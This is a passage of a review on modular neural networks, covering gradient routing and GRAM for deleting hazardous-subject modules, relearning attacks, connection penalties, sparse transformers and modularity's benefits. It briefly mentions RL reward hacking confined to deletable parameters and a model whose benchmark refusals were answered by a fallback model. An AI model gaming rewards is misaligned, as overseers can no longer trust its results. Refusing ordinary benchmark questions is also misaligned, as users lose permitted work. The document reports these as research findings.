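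Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. Blocking gradients at activations, as Cloud and colleagues did, also disturbs the updates to earlier layers and still lets labelled text change some of the core's weights. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally and then discard those for the parameters that should stay fixed. If biology is the subject to isolate, their rules are:

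| Label on the text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Core and module | Module |
| Other subject | Core | Core |
| Uncertain | Core and module | Core and module |

The second row teaches the core to work without the module, which matters if someone is going to delete it.

### Learning from unlabelled text

Cloud and colleagues argue that labels are usually incomplete, so developers can't simply leave all the virology out of their data. They say that routing some of the virology data to particular parameters can cause what the model learns from the rest to end up in those parameters too, an effect they call absorption.

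In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. The model also came to use that dimension for related words they had not routed, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

This probably happens because, as in the interference argument, each example mainly changes the weights of the neurons it activates. Once training on labelled text has made some of the module's neurons respond to virology, unlabelled virology text will also activate them, so they will receive a large share of the update. They also improve the prediction, which leaves less error for the core to correct.

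Shilov and colleagues studied a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a small module for Spanish. They measured the gradients from Spanish text without any routing. As expected, the module's parameters received much larger updates, relative to their size, than the core's.

They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the core when some of the Spanish was unlabelled. With 20% of it unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the model with its module removed predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage would be 100%, because an ordinary model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these are tiny models, and two languages are much easier to tell apart than virology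 and general biology.

Early results on harder subjects were mixed. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. The effect became selective after they repaired the model with a little training on web text and then retrained it on two hazardous examples, which left the loss 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above on web text.

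Shilov and colleagues had better results with a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Their biology module had one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward neurons. For any given loss on other subjects, deleting the module raised the loss on biology more than removing biology articles from the training data did, even when articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science were removed too. However, the model learned general knowledge about 5% more slowly.

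### How GRAM works

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. GRAM stands for "gradient-routed auxiliary modules". Each layer keeps its usual feedforward network as a core and gains one small network for each special subject. The layer's output is

*h*_out = Σ *mᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*h*_in)

where *E*₁ is the core, the other *Eᵢ* are the modules, and *mᵢ* is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. There is no router. During training the label on the data sets the switches, and afterwards the developer does.

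Each batch of training text comes from either the general data or one special subject, and two probabilities control what happens:

- On a batch about virology, the core and the virology module both run, and the module always learns. The core, including attention and everything else the subjects share, learns only with probability *p*_as ("auxiliary spread").
- On a general batch, the core runs and learns. With probability *p*_cr ("core robustness"), one randomly chosen module also runs and learns.

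A higher *p*_as lets virology text improve the core, but it also leaves more virology knowledge there after the module is removed. In the main experiments, the core learned from 30% or 50% of the special batches, so GRAM allows some leakage by design. The second probability keeps the core and modules from interfering with each other. Without it, modules never see general text, and switching one on makes the model worse at general text. If a module is on for every general batch, the core comes to depend on having one.

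### Measuring what a model has lost

Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio instead of raw loss. They train an ordinary model on all the data and find the point in training at which it predicts a subject as well as the model they are testing. The compute ratio is the fraction of the ordinary model's training completed by that point.

Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology is 2.68 at step 5,000 and 2.50 when training ends at step 10,000. A GRAM model that scores 2.68 with its virology module off has a compute ratio of 0.5. Its loss is only 7% higher than the ordinary model's final loss, because loss falls quickly at first and then slowly, so a model halfway through training has already learned most of what it will learn. Ratios can exceed 1 because the researchers fit a curve to the ordinary model's progress and extend it past the end of training.

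In a small model trained on stories, raising *p*_as from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 for subjects whose module was on, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed subjects. Even when *p*_as was 0 and the core never learned from the special stories, the core predicted them as well as an ordinary model did after about two-thirds of its training.

### Results beside data filtering

The story model has 26 million parameters and a module for each of four of the 48 topics, including aliens. In figures that Roland and colleagues published separately, switching off the aliens module lowered the ratio for alien stories from 0.99 to 0.69 and changed the ratios for general stories and the other three topics by less than 0.01. The definition of a module requires this selective loss. A model trained without alien stories also had a ratio of 0.69 on them.

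In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside. With the module on, the model continued the story by having him find a small alien in his yard. The story was still fluent when the module was off, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code. The special subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three other methods. Data filtering trains a separate model for each combination of subjects. Another method trains one model without the special subjects, freezes it, and adds a LoRA adapter for each subject. The third, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method, meant to remove knowledge from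 a finished model by training it to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

These are the average compute ratios over five configurations, one with no special subject and four with one each. The last column gives the ratio for removed subjects after an attacker fine-tunes the model on about half a million tokens of each:

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed, then relearned |
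|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removes subjects about as well as filtering does and is a little easier to retrain. It scores higher on the subjects it keeps, but this is less impressive because its training sampled special text three or four times as often as that text's share of the data. MaxEnt seems to remove the most knowledge, but most of it comes back when the attacker fine-tunes the model. Shilov and colleagues found the same contrast with another unlearning method, RMU. Their Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, as many as a strictly filtered model, while the model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

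The ratio averaged 0.54 but varied widely between subjects. With only the virology module on, the GRAM model's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The LoRA version had a similar spread, so the cause is probably the data. Roland and colleagues had removed Lisp from the general code, but they labelled text by its source, so a web page about computer viruses would have counted as general text. The core could therefore learn a good deal of cybersecurity without seeing a paper from the cybersecurity collection.

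Finer labels might help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a classifier to remove individual medical tokens from the training text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Their subject and compute measure differ from GRAM's, but the gap between the two results shows how much material on a subject can remain in documents that are mainly about something else.

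### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. The amount of training text grew with the model. These are the ratios for the removed subjects at four of the sizes:

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after relearning | GRAM, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
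| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stays close to filtering throughout, and removal seems to improve with model size, but only relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects.

The growing resistance to relearning also depends partly on the design of the test. The attacker always has about half a million tokens per subject, which is roughly a fifth of what the smallest ordinary model saw of each subject in training but only about 0.2% of what the largest did. An attacker whose data grew with the model would probably do better. The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters also come from single runs.

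### Cost and combinations

GRAM produces the five configurations in the 800-million-parameter test with one training run, which uses the same total compute as an ordinary run, while filtering needs five runs. The difference grows with the number of subjects, since four switches give 2⁴ = 16 combinations and filtering would need a run for each. However, GRAM makes the model larger, because each module adds about 10% to the width of the feedforward networks.

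LoRA adapters also need only the equivalent of one training run, and they match GRAM in the main comparison. They are simpler because pretraining doesn't have to change. Separable modules therefore don't require gradient routing, at least when the labels are complete.

GRAM did better than the LoRA model when several subjects were switched on together. Switching on all four modules, a combination that never occurred in training, lowered GRAM's ratio from 0.96 to 0.90 for general text and from 0.99 to 0.95 for virology. Switching on all four adapters lowered the LoRA model's ratio from 0.95 to 0.76 for general text and from 0.95 to 0.78 for virology.

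The other advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters and hid the labels on half of the data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general. GRAM ran and trained every part of the model on it, relying on absorption to send each subject to the right module. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other methods. Fine-tuning by an attacker raised GRAM's ratio to 0.76 and barely changed the other two, so much of the advantage disappeared.

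This test is also easier than real use, because the missing labels were a random half. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as virology written in slang, and a module might not absorb text that differs from its labelled examples. Roland and colleagues also had to shrink the modules to get good results, and they have not directly tested whether absorption caused those results.

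Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to reinforcement learning in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They confine cheating to parameters that they later delete.

### What people have to decide

As with FlexOlmo, developers have to choose the subjects before training. If they later discover that knowledge of, say, explosives is dangerous, they can't switch it off unless it has its own module. One module per subject also becomes impractical when there are very many subjects. With 20 story topics, the most that Roland and colleagues tried, the separation weakened slightly but held.

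*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids needing a separate module for each source. It treated each of about six million Wikipedia articles as a source and gave it a random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer, alongside 500 shared neurons that every article used. Facts found in only one article tended to be stored in that article's set, because the shared neurons kept receiving conflicting updates from other articles. Running the model with a similar article's set instead removed most of those facts and preserved facts that appeared in several articles. But each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles (6,000,000 × 100/8,000), so an article's knowledge is tied to a combination of neurons rather than to any neuron used only for that article.

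Some knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly. Understanding how vaccines work requires much of the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous, so a core that is good at general biology will contain some of it. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that when two abilities overlap like this, removing one may necessarily harm the other. A user can also restore missing knowledge by pasting it into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is.

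None of the GRAM experiments included instruction tuning, so it is also unclear whether the separation would last through it. The experiments measured only how well models predict text, not whether they could complete a virology task. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company collaborated on the research but has not used GRAM in its production models.

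GRAM's subject labels, like others, are too coarse to separate language from reasoning. In three sentences that Roland and colleagues chose as illustrations, deleting a module mainly made technical words such as "fission" and "viral" harder to predict and had almost no effect on grammatical words. The core apparently handles the grammar for every subject. It may also do most of the reasoning, but these experiments can't show whether grammar and reasoning are separate within it.

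Deleting a module also doesn't explain how it worked. A developer can know that a group of neurons holds most of what the model learned from virology papers without knowing which facts it holds or how the model combines them. Each module is an ordinary feedforward network, and its neurons may be as hard to interpret as any others.

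## Penalties and sparsity that separate a network's connections

Gradient routing relies on people to label data. Other methods use no labels and instead restrict the network's connections. They penalise connections between groups of neurons, penalise long connections, or remove most connections. The connections in the resulting networks often look modular, but the groups of neurons have developed clearly separate functions only in small networks whose tasks already split into independent parts.

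### A network as a graph

A neural network can be treated as a weighted graph. Each neuron is a point, and a line joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, with a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. Clusterability is how far the neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured it with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

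n-cut = Σ (strength of connections leaving group *i*) / (total strength of connections at the neurons of group *i*)

Suppose neurons A to D send signals to neurons E and F with these weights, and one group is A, B and E while the other is C, D and F:

| From | To E | To F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | −2 |

The connections between the two groups have a total strength of 3. Those inside the first group add up to 5, and each counts twice because both of its ends are in the group, so the first group's total is 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. The second group's total is 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. The n-cut is 3/13 + 3/11 ≈ 0.50. Dividing by the number of groups gives about 0.25, so on average about a quarter of the connection strength at a group's neurons leads out of the group.

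Checking every possible grouping would take far too long, so researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering. It gives each neuron *i* a number *uᵢ*, chosen to keep Σ *Aᵢⱼ*(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*)² small, where *Aᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection between neurons *i* and *j*. Strongly connected neurons therefore get similar numbers. The best solutions are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the connection strengths. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the algorithm takes *k* of these eigenvectors, uses them as *k* coordinates for each neuron, and runs *k*-means to group neurons with similar coordinates.

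Any network with uneven weights will have some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Several well-known image classifiers were more clusterable than nearly all of their shuffled copies. Small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits were too, especially with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

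The differences were small, though. In one test with four clusters, digit networks trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 1.84, compared with 2.04 for their shuffled copies. Dividing the n-cut by four gives the average share of connection strength at a cluster's neurons that led out of the cluster, which was about 46% in the trained networks and 51% in the shuffled copies. Even after pruning had removed 90% of their weights, the trained networks were far from splitting into separate parts.

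Filan and colleagues also tried to increase clusterability by penalising the eigenvalues that spectral clustering uses. The penalty lowered the average n-cut of small digit networks from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffled copies of the penalised networks averaged 8.14. The penalty had apparently changed the sizes of the weights more than it had grouped them. It worked better when combined with pruning: seven of ten penalised networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies, compared with four of ten networks trained without the penalty. Test accuracy in the pruned networks fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

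### Training for clusterability

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler measure that training can optimise directly. For a weight matrix *W* whose inputs and outputs both belong to clusters, it is

*C* = (Σ *Wᵢⱼ*² over connections inside a cluster) / (Σ *Wᵢⱼ*² over all connections)

In the example above, the squared connection strengths inside the clusters add up to 9 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 21 and those between clusters add up to 3, so *C* = 21/24 = 0.875. If a single connection of strength 3 replaced the three weak ones between the clusters, the n-cut would stay the same but *C* would fall to 21/30 = 0.70, because squaring gives strong connections more weight.

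With *k* equal clusters chosen at random, *C* is about 1/*k*. Golechha and colleagues used spectral clustering to look for better groupings in ordinary trained networks and found little improvement. An image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, reached a *C* of only 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. This fits the earlier results, since a network can be slightly more clusterable than chance and still be highly entangled.

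The network is trained to separate the clusters by minimising the prediction loss minus λ*C*, where *C* measures clusterability and λ sets its weight. The neurons are split in order into four equal clusters, with no prior search for a good split, and each cluster's function develops during training.

The penalty separates weights effectively. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The model solved the task with every component fully divided, apparently using the same algorithm as an ordinary model. They also fine-tuned the language model Pythia-70M on Wikipedia, applying the penalty to the matrices into and out of its feedforward networks. With four clusters, its clusterability rose from 0.24, about chance, to 0.97.

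Separating clusters' connections with a penalty did not make the clusters specialise in function. Golechha and colleagues tested this by switching off one cluster at a time, or all but one. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters also specialised in categories in a network trained without the penalty. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on chemistry questions. Its clusters hardly specialised by type of question with or without the penalty, and the penalised model was less accurate. Similar tests on GPT-2 are inconclusive because the paper's main text and appendix interpret the results in opposite ways.

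An earlier workshop version of this work, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), makes a more optimistic claim in its abstract, that clusters learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for CIFAR-10 categories. The later comparison supports the finding of smaller circuits but gives no reason to attribute the clusters' specialisation to the penalty.

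Circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. The penalty seems to have reorganised the circuits, at least in these small image networks, and probably didn't shrink them just by deleting connections between clusters. Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 of these connections. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs in four equal clusters would actually have 3,072, but even that is only about 1% of the network's 271,424 parameters. The researchers did not measure circuit size in the language models because the search required too much computation.

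### Neurons with positions in space

The clusterability loss requires choosing the number and size of the clusters. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, avoid this by giving each neuron a position and penalizing long connections. They call the method Brain-Inspired Modular Training because long connections in a brain take up space and energy. Ordinary training does not favor placing related neurons near each other, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the network's output nor the usual penalties.

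The training objective is

loss = prediction loss + λ Σ *d* |*w*|

where *w* is a connection's weight and *d* is its length (biases add a similar term). Suppose neighbouring layers are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.5 between neurons directly in line costs 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If one neuron is also 1 unit to the side, the length is 1.1 and the cost is 0.55, eleven times as much. Gradient descent can shrink weights but can't move neurons, so every few hundred steps the method also swaps the positions of important neurons when this shortens their connections.

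Liu and colleagues trained one network to compute two unrelated formulas, *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄) and (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³. As they had hoped, the network split into two disconnected parts, each with its own two inputs and one output, although they had not specified which inputs belonged together.

The network trained on modular addition had three visibly separate parts, but removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to majority voting. The separately wired parts all contribute to the same answer instead of each doing a different job.

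The method lowered accuracy in classifying handwritten digits only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%. On the formulas, the error rose by between 28% and about eleven times but stayed low. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a two-layer transformer, but only on a toy regression problem, and they say it is unclear whether the method would work at larger scales.

### Modules for moving in different directions

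Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act from rewards. Their agents moved around tiny grids, either avoiding obstacles to reach a goal or finding the correct one of two keys. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons controlled each agent.

They replaced the penalty *d*|*w*| with roughly log(*d*|*w*| + 1), which favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. For connections of length 1, for example, two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 2 × log 2 = 1.39, while a single weight of 2 has a penalty of log 3 = 1.10. They then found modules automatically with a method that looks for well-separated groups of neurons that are active together.

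The networks split into one module for moving left and right, another for up and down, and, in a three-dimensional grid, a third for forward and back. Soligo and colleagues tested this by setting a module's parameters to a large negative value, which effectively disables it. Disabling the up–down module in one network reduced up and down moves by 95%. In the obstacle grids, agents with a disabled module succeeded less often, but the share of their actions that ended in failure didn't rise, so they still acted sensibly using the remaining modules.

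This is the clearest match between structure and function among these methods, but the conditions were favourable because an agent's horizontal distance from the goal matters mostly for moving left or right. The two modules in the key task still shared the input that identified the correct key, since neither could work without it.

When modules first appeared, average success fell by 11% to 13% in the obstacle grids and by less than 1% in the key task. The networks also had at least about 90% fewer parameters. In the simple game of Pong, only one module formed.

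### Transformers with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) force most weights to be zero, so that a neuron can read from and write to only a few places. They do this without defining groups or distances.

Training starts with a dense network. After each update, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number it keeps. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A mixture of experts is not sparse in this sense, because nearly all its weights are nonzero.

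The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target when they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance on that circuit's task.

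One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

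Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

Small circuits aren't necessarily modules. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses only nine. Some neurons, but not all, have a single meaning across all the training text, and more complex tasks share more parts. The ablations show that a circuit is necessary for its task, but not that removing it leaves other tasks unaffected.

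*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights are interpretable on their own, a far larger share than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think frontier models are unlikely ever to be built this way.

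They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end with a colon, showed a weaker effect. These are early results from a four-layer model.

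### Limiting activity instead of weights

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, limit which units can be active rather than constraining the weights. During training, learned gates keep only the *k* highest-scoring units on. The model runs both with and without these gates, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. Removing the gates after training leaves an ordinary transformer.

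The researchers trained models of about 3 million parameters on simple children's stories and extracted circuits for indirect object identification, the task of choosing "Mary" over "John". The circuit had 79 edges in the ordinary model and 30 in the model with *k* = 4 and separate gates in each layer. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was about 15% higher in the second model (6.58, compared with 5.73).

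They describe this as more interpretability with less sparsity because the L1 norm rose from 0.44 to 0.76. But the L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the weights and doesn't count zeros, so doubling every weight would double it without adding a connection. The result therefore doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who directly limit the number of nonzero weights. It suggests that circuits can shrink without the weights getting smaller overall.

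Circuits also didn't shrink steadily as *k* fell. With separate gates in each layer, they had 36 edges at *k* = 8, 30 at *k* = 4, 54 at *k* = 2 and 36 at *k* = 1. Ferrao and colleagues measured circuits on only one task, so the smaller circuits don't show that other tasks use different parts of the network.

### Moving a skill into fewer neurons

If skills were already in separate neurons, developers could make a specialised model by deleting the neurons used for other skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether this works. They started with artificial tasks in which a network must determine whether certain sets of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Some of these tasks combined several simpler ones.

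None of 40 networks learned a four-part task when trained only on it, but 27 of 40 did when the training data also included its parts. A skill may therefore depend on parts of the network that first developed for simpler skills, which would limit how separate the skills can be.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks and removed the neurons that mattered least for one family. Many networks could still partly perform the other family's tasks, and a little training restored their performance, because both families used some of the same neurons. The amount of overlap varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

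To concentrate the wanted skill, they trained further on that skill alone with a group lasso penalty:

*R* = Σ over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

Suppose two neurons have two weights each. If one neuron's weights are 3 and 4 and the other's are both zero, *R* = √(9 + 16) = 5. If one neuron has the 3, the other has the 4, and the remaining weights are zero, *R* = 3 + 4 = 7. The penalty therefore favours setting all of a neuron's weights to zero. After training with it, Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and the unwanted skill no longer came back. This method concentrates one skill in fewer neurons and erases the other, so it doesn't produce a network with a separate module for each.

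Michaud and colleagues had less success narrowing Llama-3.2-1B to Python code. The penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at predicting code, and it was more efficient to skip the penalty, prune immediately and retrain briefly. After moderate retraining, removing random parts worked about as well as removing those scored as least important for Python. They take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, at least none that they can identify with their importance scores. But retraining can also repair the damage from removing the wrong parts, which hides differences in how much each part contributed to the skill. They didn't test what the pruned Llama models could still do besides Python.

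### Scale and separation

| Method | Largest network | Whether jobs separated |
|---|---|---|
| Clusterability loss | Gemma, 1 billion parameters (fine-tuning) | No more than in ordinary networks |
| Brain-Inspired Modular Training | Transformer with two layers and 32-number vectors | For independent formulas, but not for modular addition |
| Distance penalty in reinforcement learning | Two hidden layers of 32 neurons | Yes, by direction of movement |
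| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Small circuits, some with shared parts |
| Self-ablation | About 3 million parameters | Smaller circuit for one task |
| Group lasso | Llama, 1 billion parameters (further training) | One skill kept and another erased in toy networks; unclear in Llama |

The two methods that reached a billion parameters further trained existing models, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. This may be less effective, since the model's skills are already organised. In their language models, Golechha and colleagues divided only the feedforward matrices, so attention could still mix information between clusters in every layer.

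A larger difficulty is that a penalty on connections doesn't depend on what the connections do. Four clusters could each handle one subject, or each handle a quarter of every subject, and receive the same clusterability score. In the grid worlds, dividing the work by direction also gave the lowest wiring penalty. Language has no such obvious split, because almost every sentence needs several skills at once. EMO and GRAM avoid this problem by tying parts of the network to particular documents or labels. Combining either method with a wiring penalty would show whether the parts become easier to separate when the training rule controls both their data and their connections.

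## Whether modularity makes models more capable or easier to interpret

Most ways of inducing modules lower accuracy somewhat or require more compute or memory, so they are only worth using if modular models are better in some other respect. Researchers have argued that such models would reason better, learn from less data, and be easier to update and understand. There is good evidence that separate parts make updating easier. The evidence that capable models need modules is weak, and dividing a model into modules solves only part of the problem of interpreting it.

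### The argument that capable models need modules

The capability argument of Mahowald and colleagues has three premises:

1. Using language well takes both formal and functional competence.
2. The human brain has both, and handles them with separate mechanisms.
3. Training on next-word prediction gives models formal competence, but their functional competence stays patchy unless developers add special fine-tuning or outside modules.

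Mahowald and colleagues conclude that models will need to be modular to succeed at real-life language use. Their evidence for the third premise comes from models of 2024 and earlier. GPT-4 was good at arithmetic with small numbers but not with large ones. Language models also did worse than chance at tracking a character's beliefs once the stories included simple controls, such as someone telling the character the truth, although researchers had claimed that models could work out what a character falsely believes. Developers had improved results by connecting models to mathematical software or to a program that tracks each character's beliefs, and Mahowald and colleagues saw this as a move towards the brain's division of labour.

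The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because better training might also fix patchy reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues grant that a non-modular system could behave the same way. They also make the weaker claim that separating the two competences in the architecture is perhaps the "most fail-safe path" to humanlike language use.

Newer results count against the third premise. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these two versions of one model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model a score of 65 on an index that combines nine difficult tests, the highest of 74 models. The median for comparable models was 40.

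These results can't settle whether capable models need modules. The strong claim is false if Fable 5.2 has no internal division between language and reasoning, but could still be true if it has one. Outsiders can't check, because the model is proprietary and Artificial Analysis lists neither its architecture nor its number of parameters. The same is true of most frontier models.

Some benchmark scores also come from systems with several parts. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. A page of notes with the same title reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. Designers built in the search engine and the code interpreter as modules, so the higher score belongs to a modular system. But the tools added only about eight points, so most of the ability was in the model itself.

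A second model can also contribute to a benchmark score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5 in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. Fable's ranking dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. Fable 5.2's index score of 65 also comes from a version with a fallback model.

Open models allow a better test, since researchers can look inside them. Hanna and colleagues point out that either result would be informative. If models that struggle with functional tasks have no division, new architectures or training methods may be needed to create one. If they already have a division and still struggle, then division isn't enough. The same reasoning extends to models that do well:

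| | Weak at functional tasks | Strong at functional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No division | New designs or training may help | Division isn't necessary |
| Clear division | Division isn't sufficient | Fits the argument without proving it |

The large models that Han and colleagues studied are closest to the bottom right, with a partial division and fairly strong reasoning. They also differ from weaker models in size and training, so the division may have nothing to do with their ability. A fair test would compare models that differ only in how modular they are. MiCRo, which has separate experts for language and logic, scored below a dense model on seven of eight scores. EMO, which divides its experts by topic, scored slightly below a matched standard mixture on most tests. Neither comparison supports the argument, though both models are small and a benefit could still appear at larger sizes.

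### Reusing a part for a new problem

Another argument for modules is that a network could combine them to solve new problems. Suppose a network is trained to compute *a* × *b* and (*c* + *d*) × *e*, where every letter stands for a number from 0 to 9. In the second problem, the first factor, *c* + *d*, can be as large as 18. If the same part of the network does the multiplying in both problems, it is trained on both, and it may also handle 15 × 7 when *a* is 15 and *b* is 7. If the network has a separate multiplier for each problem, the first multiplier is never trained on a number above 9. Handling new combinations of familiar parts is called systematic or compositional generalisation.

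This benefit requires reuse as well as specialisation. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás and colleagues tested small networks for both. They trained each network, froze its weights, and searched for the smallest subset that could still do one part of the task.

In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than in the first and last ones, so the network had partly specialised. In another, a feedforward network and a recurrent network each received two pairs of numbers through separate inputs and had to add each pair. Both networks learned addition twice, although using a single adder for both pairs would have been more efficient. When the researchers removed every weight that the first sum needed, the feedforward network still got the second sum right 94%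 of the time, while its accuracy on the first fell to 20%. For the recurrent network, the figures were 100% and 2%.

Each of those adders would pass a removal test, because deleting it damages one sum and leaves the other mostly intact. A network can therefore have cleanly separated modules without the reuse that is supposed to make them valuable.

An experiment with handwritten digits gave a similar result. Each new task used the same images with the pixels scrambled in a different order, so a network could have relearned its first layer and kept the rest, but it used new weights in the later layers for as long as it had spare ones. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard for standard networks because the same weights must both transform information and carry it to the right place. For example, two sources of numbers can share an adder only if the numbers from both reach it in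 the same format.

They also tested a recurrent network and a transformer on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained the networks on every kind of combination, then kept only the weights needed for a subset of the commands, such as one in which "jump" appears only by itself. The reduced networks did much worse on the combinations missing from the subset, although these follow the same rules. The networks seem to have learned special weights for particular combinations. However, the search for the needed weights rewards removing weights, so it may have found a shortcut that works for the subset even if the full network normally follows a general rule.

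The networks in these experiments are tiny and were trained on artificial tasks. Language models do reuse some parts, such as induction heads, which work on many kinds of text. But the results are still a good reason not to assume that a model with separate parts for arithmetic and grammar will combine them well.

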